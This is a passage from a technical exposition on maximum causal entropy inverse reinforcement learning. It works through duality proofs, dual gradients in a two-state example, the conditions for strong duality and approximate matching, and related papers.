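Causal entropy is easier to prove strictly concave in some related problems. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same change of variables to games with so many players that each one responds only to the distribution of the whole population. In that problem, the learner's state totals must equal the expert's, so only the split between actions can vary. With the state totals fixed, causal entropy differs from the entropy of the table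 only by a constant, so the proof of strict concavity doesn't need the log-sum inequality that Ho and Ermon use.

### A proof from one explicit cost

Suppose the expert takes every action with positive probability, and consider the cost

c_E(s,a) = −log π_E(a|s).

It charges little for the expert's usual actions and a lot for its rare ones. With this cost, the objective of reinforcement learning becomes

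E_π[c_E] − H(π) = E_π[ log π(a|s) − log π_E(a|s) ] = Σ_s d_π(s) KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_E(·|s) ),

where d_π(s) is the number of visits that π makes to s, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore 0 for the expert policy and positive for any policy that departs from it in a state it visits. Running reinforcement learning on c_E gives back the expert.

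The expert's own expected cost under c_E is E_π_E[−log π_E(a|s)], which is the definition of H(π_E). The dual value is therefore

g(c_E) = 0 − H(π_E) = −H(π_E).

No other cost has a higher dual value. The minimum over all policies is at most the value for π_E, so for any c

g(c) ≤ E_π_E[c] − H(π_E) − E_π_E[c] = −H(π_E).

This is weak duality. The finite cost c_E reaches the bound, so the best dual value equals the primal value (strong duality) and c_E attains it (dual attainment). The argument does not need Slater's condition. If the expert never takes some action in a state it visits, c_E is infinite there and this proof does not apply.

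The corollary covers every recovered cost, and so far this argument covers only one. The soft recursion supplies the rest. Take any finite cost c, with soft value V and soft-optimal policy π_c. Since π_c(a|s) = exp( V(s) − Q(s,a) ), rearranging gives

c(s,a) = −log π_c(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Add this up along a run of any policy π. The discounted V of the next state, which one step subtracts, comes back at the following step, so all these terms cancel except V at the start. The result is

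E_π[c] − H(π) = Σ_s p₀(s) V(s) + Σ_s d_π(s) KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_c(·|s) ).

The first term is the same for every policy, and it is also the minimum that appears in g(c). Setting π = π_E and rearranging gives a formula for the dual function:

g(c) = −H(π_E) − Σ_s d_E(s) KL( π_E(·|s) ‖ π_c(·|s) ),

where d_E(s) is the expert's number of visits to s. A cost reaches the maximum −H(π_E) only if the last sum is zero, which requires π_c to agree with π_E in every state the expert visits. Every recovered cost therefore induces the expert's visits.

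This second proof does not use convexity. It also shows that a suboptimal cost scores below the optimum by exactly the expected discounted divergence of its induced policy from the expert's, taken over the states the expert visits.

The two divergences run in opposite directions. The objective weights the learner's departures from the expert by the learner's own visits when the learner chooses a policy at the cost c_E, and by the expert's visits when inverse reinforcement learning chooses a cost.

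The same formula reduces to g(c) = E_π_E[ log π_c(a|s) ], the expected discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which connects the dual to maximum likelihood. Zeng and colleagues state strong duality as an equality between the best log-likelihood and the entropy of the optimal policy, but their derivation shows that the best log-likelihood equals the negative of that entropy. The minus sign is necessary when there are finitely many actions, because the log-likelihood then cannot be positive and the entropy cannot be negative.

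*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) constructs such a cost for regularisers other than entropy. Let Ω be a strongly convex function of the action probabilities that replaces negative entropy. The paper defines a reward from Ω, its gradient and π_E alone, and this reward turns reinforcement learning into minimising a discounted sum of Bregman divergences from the expert. A Bregman divergence is the height of a convex function above its tangent at a chosen point. When Ω is negative entropy, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the cost is again −log π_E.

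One version of the sparse Tsallis entropy gives

c(s,a) = ½ + ½ Σ_a′ π_E(a′|s)² − π_E(a|s),

and the divergence is half the squared distance between the two sets of action probabilities. In the two-state world, the expert's usual action then costs 0.0625 and its rare one 0.5625. These costs play the same role as 0.288 and 1.386 under ordinary entropy.

The tangent also connects the two proofs. Differentiating H(ρ) with respect to the entry for (s,a) gives −log( ρ(s,a)/d(s) ), because the two remaining terms of the derivative cancel. At ρ_E this equals c_E(s,a), so c_E is the slope of causal entropy at the expert's table. Jeon and colleagues prove more generally that their reward is the slope of the regulariser. Because c_E is the slope of H at ρ_E, L(ρ,c_E) exceeds its minimum by the height of −H above its tangent at ρ_E. Since −H is strictly convex, this height is positive everywhere except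 at ρ_E, and the divergence formula gives its size.

As in the one-variable problem, each multiplier gives the rate at which the optimal value changes as its constraint changes. Suppose the required table of visits in the two-state world moves 1% of the way from the expert's table towards that of a policy that chooses each action with equal probability in both states. Multiplying each change in visits by its multiplier and adding the results gives a predicted rise in entropy of 0.0055. The actual entropy rises from 1.1247 to 1.1301, or by about 0.0054.

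### What the entropy term contributes

Only one table satisfies the constraints of the primal problem, so the objective cannot affect the solution. Using duality on such a problem is unusual. Boyd and Vandenberghe recommend dual values as lower bounds for difficult problems, such as finding the best way to divide items into two groups. Here the primal value, −H(ρ_E), can be computed directly from the expert's table.

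The objective does affect the costs, and what reinforcement learning does with them. To see this, replace −H with zero. The primal problem still has ρ_E as its only solution. The dual function becomes

g(c) = min over ρ in D of Σ_s,a c(s,a) ( ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a) ),

which is never positive, since ρ_E itself gives 0. The zero cost reaches that bound, so strong duality holds and a finite cost attains the dual value. Yet ordinary reinforcement learning on the zero cost may return any policy at all. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof go through, and step 4 fails.

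In the two-state world, choosing a different optimal cost would not help, because without entropy any cost that makes the expert optimal also makes every other policy optimal. The main point of the corollary is therefore that, with entropy in the objective, reinforcement learning with an optimal cost produces only the expert's table.

Other strictly convex objectives, such as the negative entropy of the table itself, would also single out ρ_E. Neu and colleagues compare the table's entropy with causal entropy in the average-reward setting. The table's entropy leads to a joint minimisation over the multipliers V of all states. Causal entropy leads to equations that closely resemble Bellman's, the standard equations for optimal values in reinforcement learning, so a variant of value iteration can solve the inner problem.

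The learner must also keep the entropy term when it uses the recovered cost. Under c_E, the policy that always switches in A and always stays in B has an expected cost of 2 × 0.288 = 0.575, while the expert's is 1.125. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which minimizes only expected cost, would therefore take the expert's most common action every time instead of mixing actions as the expert does. With the entropy term, the deterministic policy's objective is still 0.575, but the expert's is lower, at 1.125 − 1.125 = 0.

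The formula for c_E shows that a suitable cost exists, but computing c_E requires knowing π_E. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore has to approximate such a cost by comparing the learner's behavior with the expert's.

### The dual gradient in the two-state world

For a fixed table ρ, L is linear in the Lagrange multipliers. The dual function g is the minimum of these linear functions over ρ, so it is concave, and a learner can move towards its maximum by gradient ascent.

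Suppose c(s,a) rises by a small amount ε. If the learner kept its present table, L would change by ε times the learner's visits to (s,a) minus the expert's. The learner also adjusts its policy to the new cost, but it started from a minimum, so the saving from a small adjustment is of order ε². The gradient of the dual function is therefore

∂g/∂c(s,a) = ρ_c(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a),

where ρ_c is the occupancy measure of the soft-optimal policy for c. Climbing the dual raises the cost of whatever the learner does more often than the expert and lowers the cost of whatever it does less often. Gleave and Toyer obtain the same comparison for features. They compute the learner's side by solving the soft recursion and running the resulting policy forward, and take the expert's side directly from the demonstrations. They work with rewards, so their dual is a minimisation and the weights move the other way.

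When the cost is zero everywhere, the soft-optimal policy in the two-state world chooses stay and switch with equal probability. Its entropy is log 2 per step, and the discount weights sum to 2, so the dual value is −2 log 2 = −1.386. The next state is always equally likely to be A or B, which gives 1.5 discounted visits to A and 0.5 to B.

| At zero cost | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
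|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's visits | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert's visits | 0.3125 | 0.9375 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| Gradient | 0.4375 | −0.1875 | −0.3125 | 0.0625 |

The learner stays in A too often and, to a smaller extent, switches in B too often. Following the gradient raises the cost of both and lowers the cost of the expert's usual actions. The gradient's entries sum to zero because both tables sum to 2. By the formula, raising only the cost of staying in A from 0 to 0.1 should raise the dual value by about 0.1 × 0.4375 = 0.044. The actual rise is 0.041, slightly less because the learner adapts to the higher cost.

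One full step adds the whole gradient to the zero cost. Solving the soft recursion again gives a policy that switches in A with probability 0.675 and stays in B with probability 0.618. Both probabilities were 0.5 before and are 0.75 for the expert. The dual value rises to −1.171. The table below compares this cost with the zero cost and c_E, listing the four pairs in the same order as before.

| Cost | Gradient | Dual value |
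|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4375, −0.1875, −0.3125, 0.0625 | −1.386 |
| 0.4375, −0.1875, −0.3125, 0.0625 | 0.124, −0.030, −0.157, 0.063 | −1.171 |
| 1.386, 0.288, 0.288, 1.386 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.125 |

Three entries of the gradient shrink after the first step, but the entry for switching in B hardly changes. The learner's probability of switching in B falls from 0.5 to 0.38, while its discounted visits to B rise from 0.5 to 0.66, and the two changes almost exactly offset each other. The gradient compares visits, so the update to a dual variable can depend on how often the learner reaches a state as well as on what it does there.

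At c_E, the soft value V is 0 in both states because the expert's action probabilities sum to 1 and −log 1 is 0. The soft-optimal policy is then exp(−c_E), which is the expert's policy. The learner's visits equal the expert's, so the gradient is zero, and the dual value is −H(π_E) = −1.125. The earlier shortfalls of 0.262 at zero cost and 0.046 after one step equal the divergences given by the formula for g.

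Repeating the step from zero, with small enough steps, leads to costs of 0.659 for staying in A, −0.220 for switching in A, −0.659 for staying in B and 0.220 for switching in B. These costs differ from c_E, whose four entries are all positive, but the dual value is again −1.125 and the soft-optimal policy is again the expert's.

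## The conditions under which the argument holds

Ho and Ermon infer strong duality from convexity alone, but convexity is not enough. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the loss is 1 at x = 0 and 0 everywhere else, and the constraint is x = 0. The set and the loss are both convex, and the constrained minimum is 1. If the multiplier on x is zero or positive, a tiny positive x brings the Lagrangian as close to 0 as we like. If the multiplier is negative, x = 1 makes the Lagrangian negative. The best dual value is therefore 0, leaving a gap of 1.

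The cause is a jump in the minimum, which drops from 1 to 0 if the constraint is x = 0.001 instead. A multiplier measures how fast the minimum falls as the constraint relaxes, so no finite multiplier can account for a jump. The earlier example of minimising e^(−x) has the same defect, because relaxing its constraint by any amount lowers the best value from 1 to 0.

### Why the matching problem has no duality gap

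Slater's condition rules out such jumps. Here it requires some table in the relative interior of D to satisfy the matching constraints. The relative interior is the polytope D without its outer faces, which in the two-state world is the triangle without its sides. Only ρ_E satisfies the constraints, so the condition holds exactly when ρ_E lies in the relative interior.

Slater's condition holds if the expert takes every action with positive probability in every state it visits. Such an expert reaches every state that any policy can reach, so its table has a positive entry wherever any table in D has one. If the expert never takes some action in a state it visits, its table lies on a face of D. Slater's condition therefore covers the same experts as the explicit cost −log π_E and excludes deterministic experts.

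For the remaining experts, we can picture the dual geometrically. Each cost c determines a plane over the set of tables, which is the highest plane with slope −c that stays on or below −H everywhere in D. The height of this plane at ρ_E is g(c), and the best dual value is the least upper bound of these heights over all costs c.

As a function of ρ_E, this upper bound is the biconjugate of −H. The convex conjugate of a function f is

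f*(y) = sup over x of ( Σ y x − f(x) ),

where "sup" means the least upper bound, and taking the conjugate twice gives the biconjugate. A standard theorem states that a convex function equals its biconjugate if it is closed, meaning that its value at a point never exceeds the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point. The loss with the jump is not closed, since its value is 1 at x = 0 and 0 at every nearby point.

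According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, a function is closed if it is continuous and its domain is a closed set. D is closed because it is the solution set of linear equations and non-strict inequalities. The function −H is continuous on D, even where the visits to a state shrink to zero. Each pair (s,a) contributes d(s) π(a|s) log π(a|s), and π log π lies between −1/e and 0, so the contribution goes to zero as d(s) does. Therefore −H is closed, and the best dual value equals −H(ρ_E) for every expert, whether or not Slater's condition holds.

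Ho and Ermon come closer to this argument in their appendix, where they prove the general theorem for regularised costs. They note that D is compact, which for a set of finite tables means closed and bounded, and use a minimax theorem to swap the minimum over tables and the maximum over costs. With a constant regulariser, this step also closes the gap in the corollary's proof. But they write a maximum over costs where the theorem gives only a least upper bound. Because the set of all costs is unbounded, there may be no cost that reaches that bound.

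### Experts who never take some action

Suppose the driver takes the ring road every morning. The choice has no randomness, so the primal value is 0. If the ring road costs 0 and the river road costs k, the driver's expected cost is 0 and the dual value is −log(1 + e^(−k)).

| Cost of the river road | Learner's probability of taking it | Dual value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 0.269 | −0.313 |
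| 2 | 0.119 | −0.127 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 |

Raising the cost of the river road always brings the dual value closer to 0, but the value never reaches 0. There is no duality gap, but the dual optimum is not attained.

The same happens for any expert that never takes some action in a state it visits. The divergence formula shows that a cost is optimal only if its soft-optimal policy agrees with the expert in every state the expert visits. A soft-optimal policy for a finite cost gives every action positive probability, so it cannot agree with this expert. Geometrically, the slope of −H in the direction of the missing action is infinite, so no plane touches the graph at ρ_E and stays below it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that the entropy term has no subgradient (the slope of such a plane) on the relative boundary.

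The corollary is vacuously true for a deterministic expert, because it describes the policy induced by any recovered cost and no such cost exists. This exception matters because, without an entropy term or further constraints, every cost has a deterministic optimal policy. The corollary may therefore be vacuous for an expert that simply minimises its expected cost.

Adding a little noise gives a useful substitute. Replace the expert policy with

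π_ε(a|s) = (1−ε) π_E(a|s) + ε / (number of actions),

and use the cost −log π_ε. In the two-state world, consider the expert that always switches in A and always stays in B. Mixing in 2% uniform noise gives its usual action a probability of 0.99 and the other action 0.01. The corresponding costs are 0.010 and 4.605. The soft-optimal policy for these costs is the noisy policy itself, so we can calculate how well it matches the original expert.

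| Action probabilities | Costs | Dual value | Total mismatch in visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.105 and 2.303 | −0.211 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.010 and 4.605 | −0.0201 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.001 and 6.908 | −0.0020 | 0.004 |

The last column is the sum of the absolute differences between the two tables of visits. Each tenfold cut in the noise reduces this sum tenfold but raises the cost of the avoided action by only about 2.3.

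The method works for every expert. Since π_ε(a|s) is at least (1−ε)π_E(a|s), the divergence of π_ε from the expert is at most −log(1−ε) in each state. The expert makes 1/(1−γ) discounted visits in total, so

−H(π_E) − g(−log π_ε) ≤ −log(1−ε) / (1−γ).

The right-hand side goes to zero with ε, which proves again that the gap is zero, without the theorem on biconjugates. The bound also shows that a learner with a longer horizon must have less noise to reach the same accuracy. At γ = 0.99, the costs 0.010 and 4.605 leave a shortfall of about 1.0 instead of 0.02.

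Other sequences of costs work too, as long as their dual values approach the upper bound. The gap between a dual value and the bound is a sum of divergences over the states that the expert visits. If the gap goes to zero, the induced action probabilities approach the expert's in each of those states, and the induced visits approach ρ_E. So a version of the corollary still holds for deterministic experts, in which nearly optimal costs induce visits that nearly match the expert's.

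The costs themselves never converge. For the driver who always takes the ring road, the dual gradient for the river road's cost is the learner's probability of taking that road. This probability shrinks as the cost rises. If gradient ascent updates only this cost, with step size 1, the probability falls to 1% after about 100 steps and to 0.1% after about 1,000.

*On the Computability of Continuous Maximum Entropy Distributions with Applications* (Leake and Vishnoi, 2020) studies this behaviour in the more general problem of finding the distribution closest to a given prior among those with a prescribed mean. Strong duality holds when the mean lies in the relative interior of the set of possible means, and the optimal multipliers must grow without limit as the mean approaches the boundary. For a broad class of priors, the size of the multipliers is at most a polynomial in the dimension and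 1/η, where η is the distance from the mean to the boundary. The running time of the paper's algorithm also depends on 1/η. The driver's cost also grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of 1/η.

We could also allow infinite costs, so that −log π_E equals infinity for actions the expert never takes. If zero times infinity counts as zero, this cost then reaches the upper bound exactly. In reinforcement learning, the infinite costs would rule out those actions. Ho and Ermon exclude this case because they require costs to be real numbers.

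A different regulariser avoids the problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare entropy with half the sum of squared visits in a world with one state and two actions, one of which costs 2 more than the other. The optimal policy takes the higher-cost action 12% of the time with entropy and never with the squared penalty. Because the slope of the squared penalty stays finite as an action's visits fall to zero, a finite cost difference can rule out that action. Here any difference of 1 or more is enough, so the demonstrations no longer determine the size of the difference.

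For sparse Tsallis entropy, the formula given earlier assigns a cost of 0 to a deterministic expert's usual action and a cost of 1 to every other action. Whether the dual optimum is attained therefore depends on both the regulariser and the expert. Restricting the class of costs also matters, because the restricted class may contain no cost that makes the expert optimal.

### Why the minimiser has to be unique

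Imitation can fail even when the duality gap is zero and the cost is optimal. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example above shows, without an entropy term the zero cost is dual optimal for every expert, and reinforcement learning with that cost may return any policy.

The same failure can occur when the optimal multiplier is unique. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 1, and a rule allows the second action at most three quarters of the time. The best permitted policy takes the second action exactly that often and earns 0.75. The only optimal multiplier on the rule is 1, which reduces the second action's value to 0. Both actions are then worth the same, so every mixture of them is optimal, including mixtures that break the rule.

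Any positive weight on entropy prevents this, because −H is strictly convex on D. If the objective is E_π[c] − βH(π) with β > 0, the cost c = −β log π_E makes the expert's occupancy measure the unique minimizer, provided the expert takes every action with positive probability. This cost approaches zero as β shrinks, and at β = 0 every occupancy measure is a minimizer.

When the weight β is small, the induced policy is very sensitive to errors in the cost. In the earlier example, the driver takes the ring road 80% of the time. At β = 1, the river road's cost is 1.386, and underestimating it by 0.01 lowers the learner's ring-road probability only to 79.8%. At β = 0.01, the correct cost is 0.0139, and the same error lowers the probability to about 60%. The bound that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove on the policy error also grows as β shrinks, in proportion to 1/√β for a given shortfall in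 performance.

### Infinite horizons and infinite spaces

The 2016 theory assumes an infinite horizon, a setting where the maximum-entropy method of 2008 generally fails. That method assigns a probability to every complete path, and Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024) explain in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* that the distribution over paths becomes ill-defined when the horizon is infinite. They use discounted causal entropy instead, and credit Zhou and colleagues with introducing it for such problems in 2018.

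Anahtarci and colleagues study mean-field games, which have many players. They make the problem convex by the same change of variables, then solve the dual by gradient descent with a constant step size and prove a convergence rate. Their method matches expected feature totals and holds the population's distribution fixed at the one observed in the expert data.

Without discounting, even the correspondence between tables and policies can fail. Suppose we measure visits in the two-state world by their long-run averages. A table that assigns half the time to staying in A and half to staying in B balances arrivals and departures. Dividing by the state totals gives the policy "always stay". But an agent that starts in A and follows this policy never visits B, so the policy does not produce the table. The discounted proof excludes this case by showing that a sum is at most γ times itself and must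 therefore be zero. When γ = 1, the inequality is true of any sum, so it no longer implies that the sum is zero.

The 2026 paper *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that under every policy the process settles into a single long-run distribution regardless of where it started. This is a strong requirement, and the two-state world does not meet it.

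The average-reward problem also lacks the contraction that discounting provides. With γ < 1, each round of the soft recursion multiplies the distance between any two sets of values by at most γ, so repeating it leads to a unique solution. Without discounting, the recursion determines values only up to an added constant. The 2026 paper restores the contraction by subtracting a shared part from all the transition probabilities. The remaining probabilities sum to less than 1, which has the effect of a discount.

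Ho and Ermon limit their theory to finite state and action spaces to avoid questions about the compactness of certain sets of functions, although they run their algorithm on continuous control tasks. Closed and bounded sets are always compact in finite dimensions, but not always in infinite dimensions. With infinite state or action spaces, the minimax theorem and the existence of an optimal policy may therefore need extra assumptions.

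The proof from an explicit cost carries over more easily, because it relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of compactness. Suppose a continuous action follows a normal distribution with mean m(s) and variance σ². Using the probability density in place of the probability, the explicit cost is

c_E(s,a) = (a − m(s))² / (2σ²) + a constant.

This cost is finite for every action but unbounded, so a theory that allows only bounded costs would exclude it. The divergence argument still works if all the expectations involved are finite. No bounded cost could replace this one when actions range over the whole real line, because the learner could then raise its entropy without limit by spreading its actions ever more widely, and no soft-optimal policy would exist.

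Part of the argument extends to Borel state spaces, a general class that includes the real line. The 2018 paper on constrained Markov decision processes discussed earlier shows that a memoryless policy can reproduce the visits of any policy in such spaces. It does not establish that entropy is continuous or that an optimal cost exists. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, whose results are for finite spaces, describe the continuous case as an infinite-dimensional convex problem and leave it to future research.

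### When the discount factor is unknown

The flow constraints multiply the visits ρ by the discount factor γ and the transition probabilities P. They are linear in ρ because γ and P are known. Adding other linear limits on visits, such as safety constraints, keeps the feasible set convex, but treating γ as an unknown may not, because the constraints would then multiply two unknowns together.

For example, in a world with a single state, the total number of discounted visits is 1/(1−γ), which is 1 when γ = 0 and 2 when γ = 0.5. Averaging the two cases gives γ = 0.25 and a total of 1.5. But γ = 0.25 requires a total of 1.333, so the average of two feasible points is not feasible.

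In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) examine this problem for several experts that share a reward but have different discount factors. They give the example of intensive care, where some teams take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. An aggressive approach corresponds to a small discount factor because it prioritizes immediate changes in the patient's condition. The learner has to infer both the shared reward and each expert's discount factor.

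A loss of convexity does not by itself prove that strong duality fails, so Yao and colleagues show directly that there is no saddle point when the experts' policies are random. They start with a reward and a set of discount factors that reproduce every expert, then raise one expert's discount factor while holding the reward fixed. A learner that keeps copying that expert still has no mismatch, because the method recalculates the expert's feature totals with the new factor. But the learner's causal entropy is higher, since later steps now count for more. For the first expert in the two-state world, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the causal entropy from 1.125 to 1.406. The original discount factors are therefore not the best response to the reward, which a saddle point would require them to be.

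Maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions solves the dual problem when the discount factor is known, but Yao and colleagues show that the maximum-likelihood solution may not reproduce the experts' policies when the factors are unknown.

The problem comes from optimising over γ, since fixing it at a wrong value can be harmless. The cost −log π_E does not contain γ and induces the expert policy at any discount factor, so a wrong fixed value does no harm when there is a single expert, the cost is unrestricted, and imitation is the only goal. It can cause errors when several experts share one reward, because there may be no reward that fits all of them at the wrong discount factors.

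Yao and colleagues tested this in three small domains with three experts each, searching over discount factors in steps of 0.01. They found a reward that reproduced all the experts only at the true discount factors. When they used just two experts in one domain, they found a suitable reward for every pair of discount factors they tested. More experts help because each one adds an equation for every state-action pair but only one new unknown per state.

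Their algorithm separates the two searches. For each proposed set of discount factors, it solves a problem that is again concave and calculates the duality gap to check whether the solution is feasible. An outer search then proposes new factors. On the simplest domain, this search converged within 50 trials, whereas a full grid search would have needed about a million.

A similar problem arises in mean-field games, because their transition probabilities depend on the population's distribution. If that distribution is also unknown, the flow constraints again contain products of unknowns. Fixing the distribution at its observed value avoids this. Anahtarci and colleagues also point out that if it isn't fixed, the policy and distribution that solve the problem may not form an equilibrium.

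### Averages over several environments

The states a policy visits also depend on the environment. Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, consider a learner that must act under several different dynamics, with a separate expert for each. One approach is to average the experts' occupancy measures and look for a single policy whose own average matches. Chae and colleagues argue that matching the averages is not guaranteed to recover the policy, because the averaged flow equation has more unknowns than equations.

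That count leaves out the flow constraints that each environment imposes separately. With those constraints, a policy has exactly one occupancy measure in each environment, and so exactly one average. We can also recover the policy from this average, because the same factor π(a|s) appears in every environment's table. Dividing the averaged visits to (s,a) by the averaged visits to s gives π(a|s).

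The real difficulty is that the average of several experts' tables may not belong to any single policy. Suppose an agent starts at a junction. In the first environment, turning left leads to a goal and turning right leads to a dead end, while in the second environment the directions are reversed. Both destinations are permanent. Each expert knows its own environment and always reaches the goal. With γ = 0.5, the averaged visits are:

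| | Junction, left | Junction, right | Goal | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| One policy that turns left with probability p | p | 1−p | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No value of p makes the rows equal. A single policy reaches the goal with probability p in the first environment and 1−p in the second, so its average probability of reaching the goal is always one half. Dividing the experts' averaged visits by the state totals gives p = 0.5, but that policy reaches the dead end half the time.

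The set of averages that single policies can produce need not be convex either. In one environment, a policy can produce a mixture of two tables by averaging the original policies at each state, weighted by how often each visits that state. Those weights can differ between environments, so one policy may not be able to produce the mixture in all of them. If the learner can observe which environment it is in, including that information in the state turns the problem into one larger environment and restores the original argument. The set of tables that a neural network with limited capacity can produce may also not be convex.

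Chae and colleagues instead compare action probabilities directly, training the learner to act like the experts in the states the learner visits. They tested their method on simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper trained at 50% and 150% of normal gravity. When tested at gravity levels between those two, its mean return was 2,887 and its minimum was 2,332, compared with 1,798 and 959 for matching the averaged occupancy measures.

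Adding a third training environment at normal gravity nearly eliminated the difference in minimum return (2,316 and 2,290). For a two-legged walker trained with three different body masses, matching averages gave the higher mean return, 4,824 against 4,753. Averaging therefore does not always fail as it does at the junction, where the two experts need opposite actions. It can work well when one way of acting suits all the environments.

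The table below lists each condition with its role in the argument and the consequence of losing it.

| Condition | Role in the argument | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is convex and closed on D | Makes the best dual value equal the primal value | The dual value can stay below the primal value |
| With entropy, the expert takes every action in each state it visits | Ensures that a finite cost is optimal | No recovered cost exists, but a sequence of growing costs can approach the expert's visits |
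| The objective is strictly convex on D | Ensures that only one table is optimal for the recovered cost | Reinforcement learning may return a policy with different visits |
| States and actions are finite | Makes D compact and keeps the explicit cost bounded for fully random experts | Existence and duality need separate proofs, and some costs have no soft-optimal policy |
| Discounting applies, with γ < 1 | Ensures that every feasible table belongs to a policy | Long-run averages need an ergodicity assumption |
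| The discount factor and dynamics are fixed | Makes the flow constraints linear | The feasible set may not be convex, and there may be no saddle point |
| All visits come from one environment | Ensures that some policy can match the expert's table | The average of several experts' tables may match no single policy |

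## Regularised costs and approximate matching

Exact matching requires the expert's true visits, ρ_E. A learner normally has only a finite set of recorded trajectories, and it can average their discounted visits to estimate a table ρ̂. Usually no policy can produce ρ̂, and the matching problem then has no solution. Penalising the cost addresses this by turning exact matching into approximate matching, as Ho and Ermon's general theorem (Proposition 3.2) shows.

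### Why exact matching fails on recorded data

Suppose a bridge jams on 10% of mornings, but happened to jam on 15% of the mornings when somebody recorded a driver crossing it. The estimated table then contains more jams than the flow constraints allow. No policy can reproduce it, because the driver's choices do not affect how often the bridge jams.

Cutting a recording short has a similar effect. In the two-state world, suppose the only demonstration stops after "switch in A, stay in B, stay in B". With γ = 0.5, the estimated table ρ̂ has 1 visit for switching in A, 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 visits for staying in B, and zero for every other entry. The flow constraint for B requires 0.5 × (1 + 0.75) = 0.875 visits rather than 0.75, so ρ̂ lies outside the set D of feasible tables.

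The dual problem then has no maximum. Because D is closed and convex, a plane separates it from ρ̂. In terms of costs, there is a cost c₀ and a positive number δ such that, for every ρ in D,

Σ c₀(s,a) ρ(s,a) ≥ Σ c₀(s,a) ρ̂(s,a) + δ.

Under c₀, the recorded behaviour has a lower cost than any policy can achieve. Multiplying c₀ by k increases the difference from δ to kδ, while the entropy term stays below log(number of actions)/(1−γ). The dual value g(kc₀) therefore grows without limit as k increases.

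One such cost for the short recording assigns 0.5 to staying in B, 1 to switching in B, −0.5 to switching in A, and 0 to staying in A. Every policy has an expected cost of 0, but the recorded table has a cost of −0.5 + 0.375 = −0.125. Scaling the cost by k gives a dual value of −1.386 + 0.125k, which is 123.6 at k = 1,000. The soft-optimal policy is still an even split in both states, because all policies have the same expected cost. The dual value can therefore rise indefinitely without the learner improving.

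The general formula for the dual makes the cause visible. For any cost c with soft value V and soft-optimal policy π_c, replacing ρ_E with ρ̂ gives

g(c) = Σ_s,a ρ̂(s,a) log π_c(a|s) + Σ_s V(s) [ p₀(s) + γ Σ_s′,a′ P(s|s′,a′) ρ̂(s′,a′) − d̂(s) ],

where d̂(s) is the estimated number of visits to s. The first sum is the log-likelihood of the recorded actions. Each bracket is the amount by which ρ̂ violates one flow constraint, which in the example is 0.125 for B. Since we can choose V and π_c independently, any nonzero bracket makes the dual unbounded.

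Even a feasible estimate has zeros that the learner should not copy. The expert switches in B a quarter of the time, but the short recording never shows this, so exact matching would forbid switching there. Ho and Ermon note that in a large environment most entries of the estimate are zero only for lack of data. The problem is worse in continuous spaces. Their simulated humanoid has 376 numbers in each observation and 17 in each action, so a learner would almost never repeat a recorded pair exactly.

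### Proposition 3.2

The dual runs away because nothing limits the size of the cost. Ho and Ermon therefore subtract a convex penalty ψ(c) from the objective:

IRL_ψ(π_E) = the cost c that maximises −ψ(c) + min_π ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_π_E[c].

The penalty may be infinite for some costs, which excludes them altogether. The proposition states that reinforcement learning on the recovered cost gives

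RL(IRL_ψ(π_E)) = arg min_π { −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) },

where ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ,

ψ*(m) = sup over c of ( Σ_s,a c(s,a) m(s,a) − ψ(c) ).

Here m is the table of mismatches. The conjugate is the largest value, over all cost functions, of the learner's total cost for these mismatches minus the penalty on the cost function.

If ψ is zero for every cost, its conjugate is 0 for a perfect match and infinite otherwise, which again requires exact matching. If instead ψ(c) = α Σ c(s,a)² with α > 0, each pair contributes the maximum over c of cm − αc², where m is the learner's excess visits to that pair. The maximum is m²/(4α), reached at c = m/(2α). The learner therefore minimises a sum of squared mismatches, which is finite for every table, and the recovered cost of each pair is proportional to m.

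The proof uses a Lagrangian that includes the penalty,

L(ρ,c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ_s,a c(s,a) ( ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a) ).

Let c̃ be the recovered cost, and let ρ_A be the table in D that minimises −H(ρ) + ψ*(ρ − ρ_E). We want to show that reinforcement learning on c̃ produces ρ_A.

1. For a fixed table ρ, the least upper bound of L over all costs is −H(ρ) + ψ*(ρ − ρ_E), by the definition of the conjugate. So ρ_A minimises this upper bound.
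2. By the definition of IRL_ψ, c̃ maximises the minimum of L over tables.
3. A minimax theorem states that these two optimal values are equal.
4. L(ρ_A,c̃) is at most the first value and at least the second, so it equals both. Therefore (ρ_A,c̃) is a saddle point, and ρ_A minimises L(ρ,c̃) over D.
5. Reinforcement learning on c̃ minimises the same function up to a constant, and strict convexity leaves only one minimiser, ρ_A.

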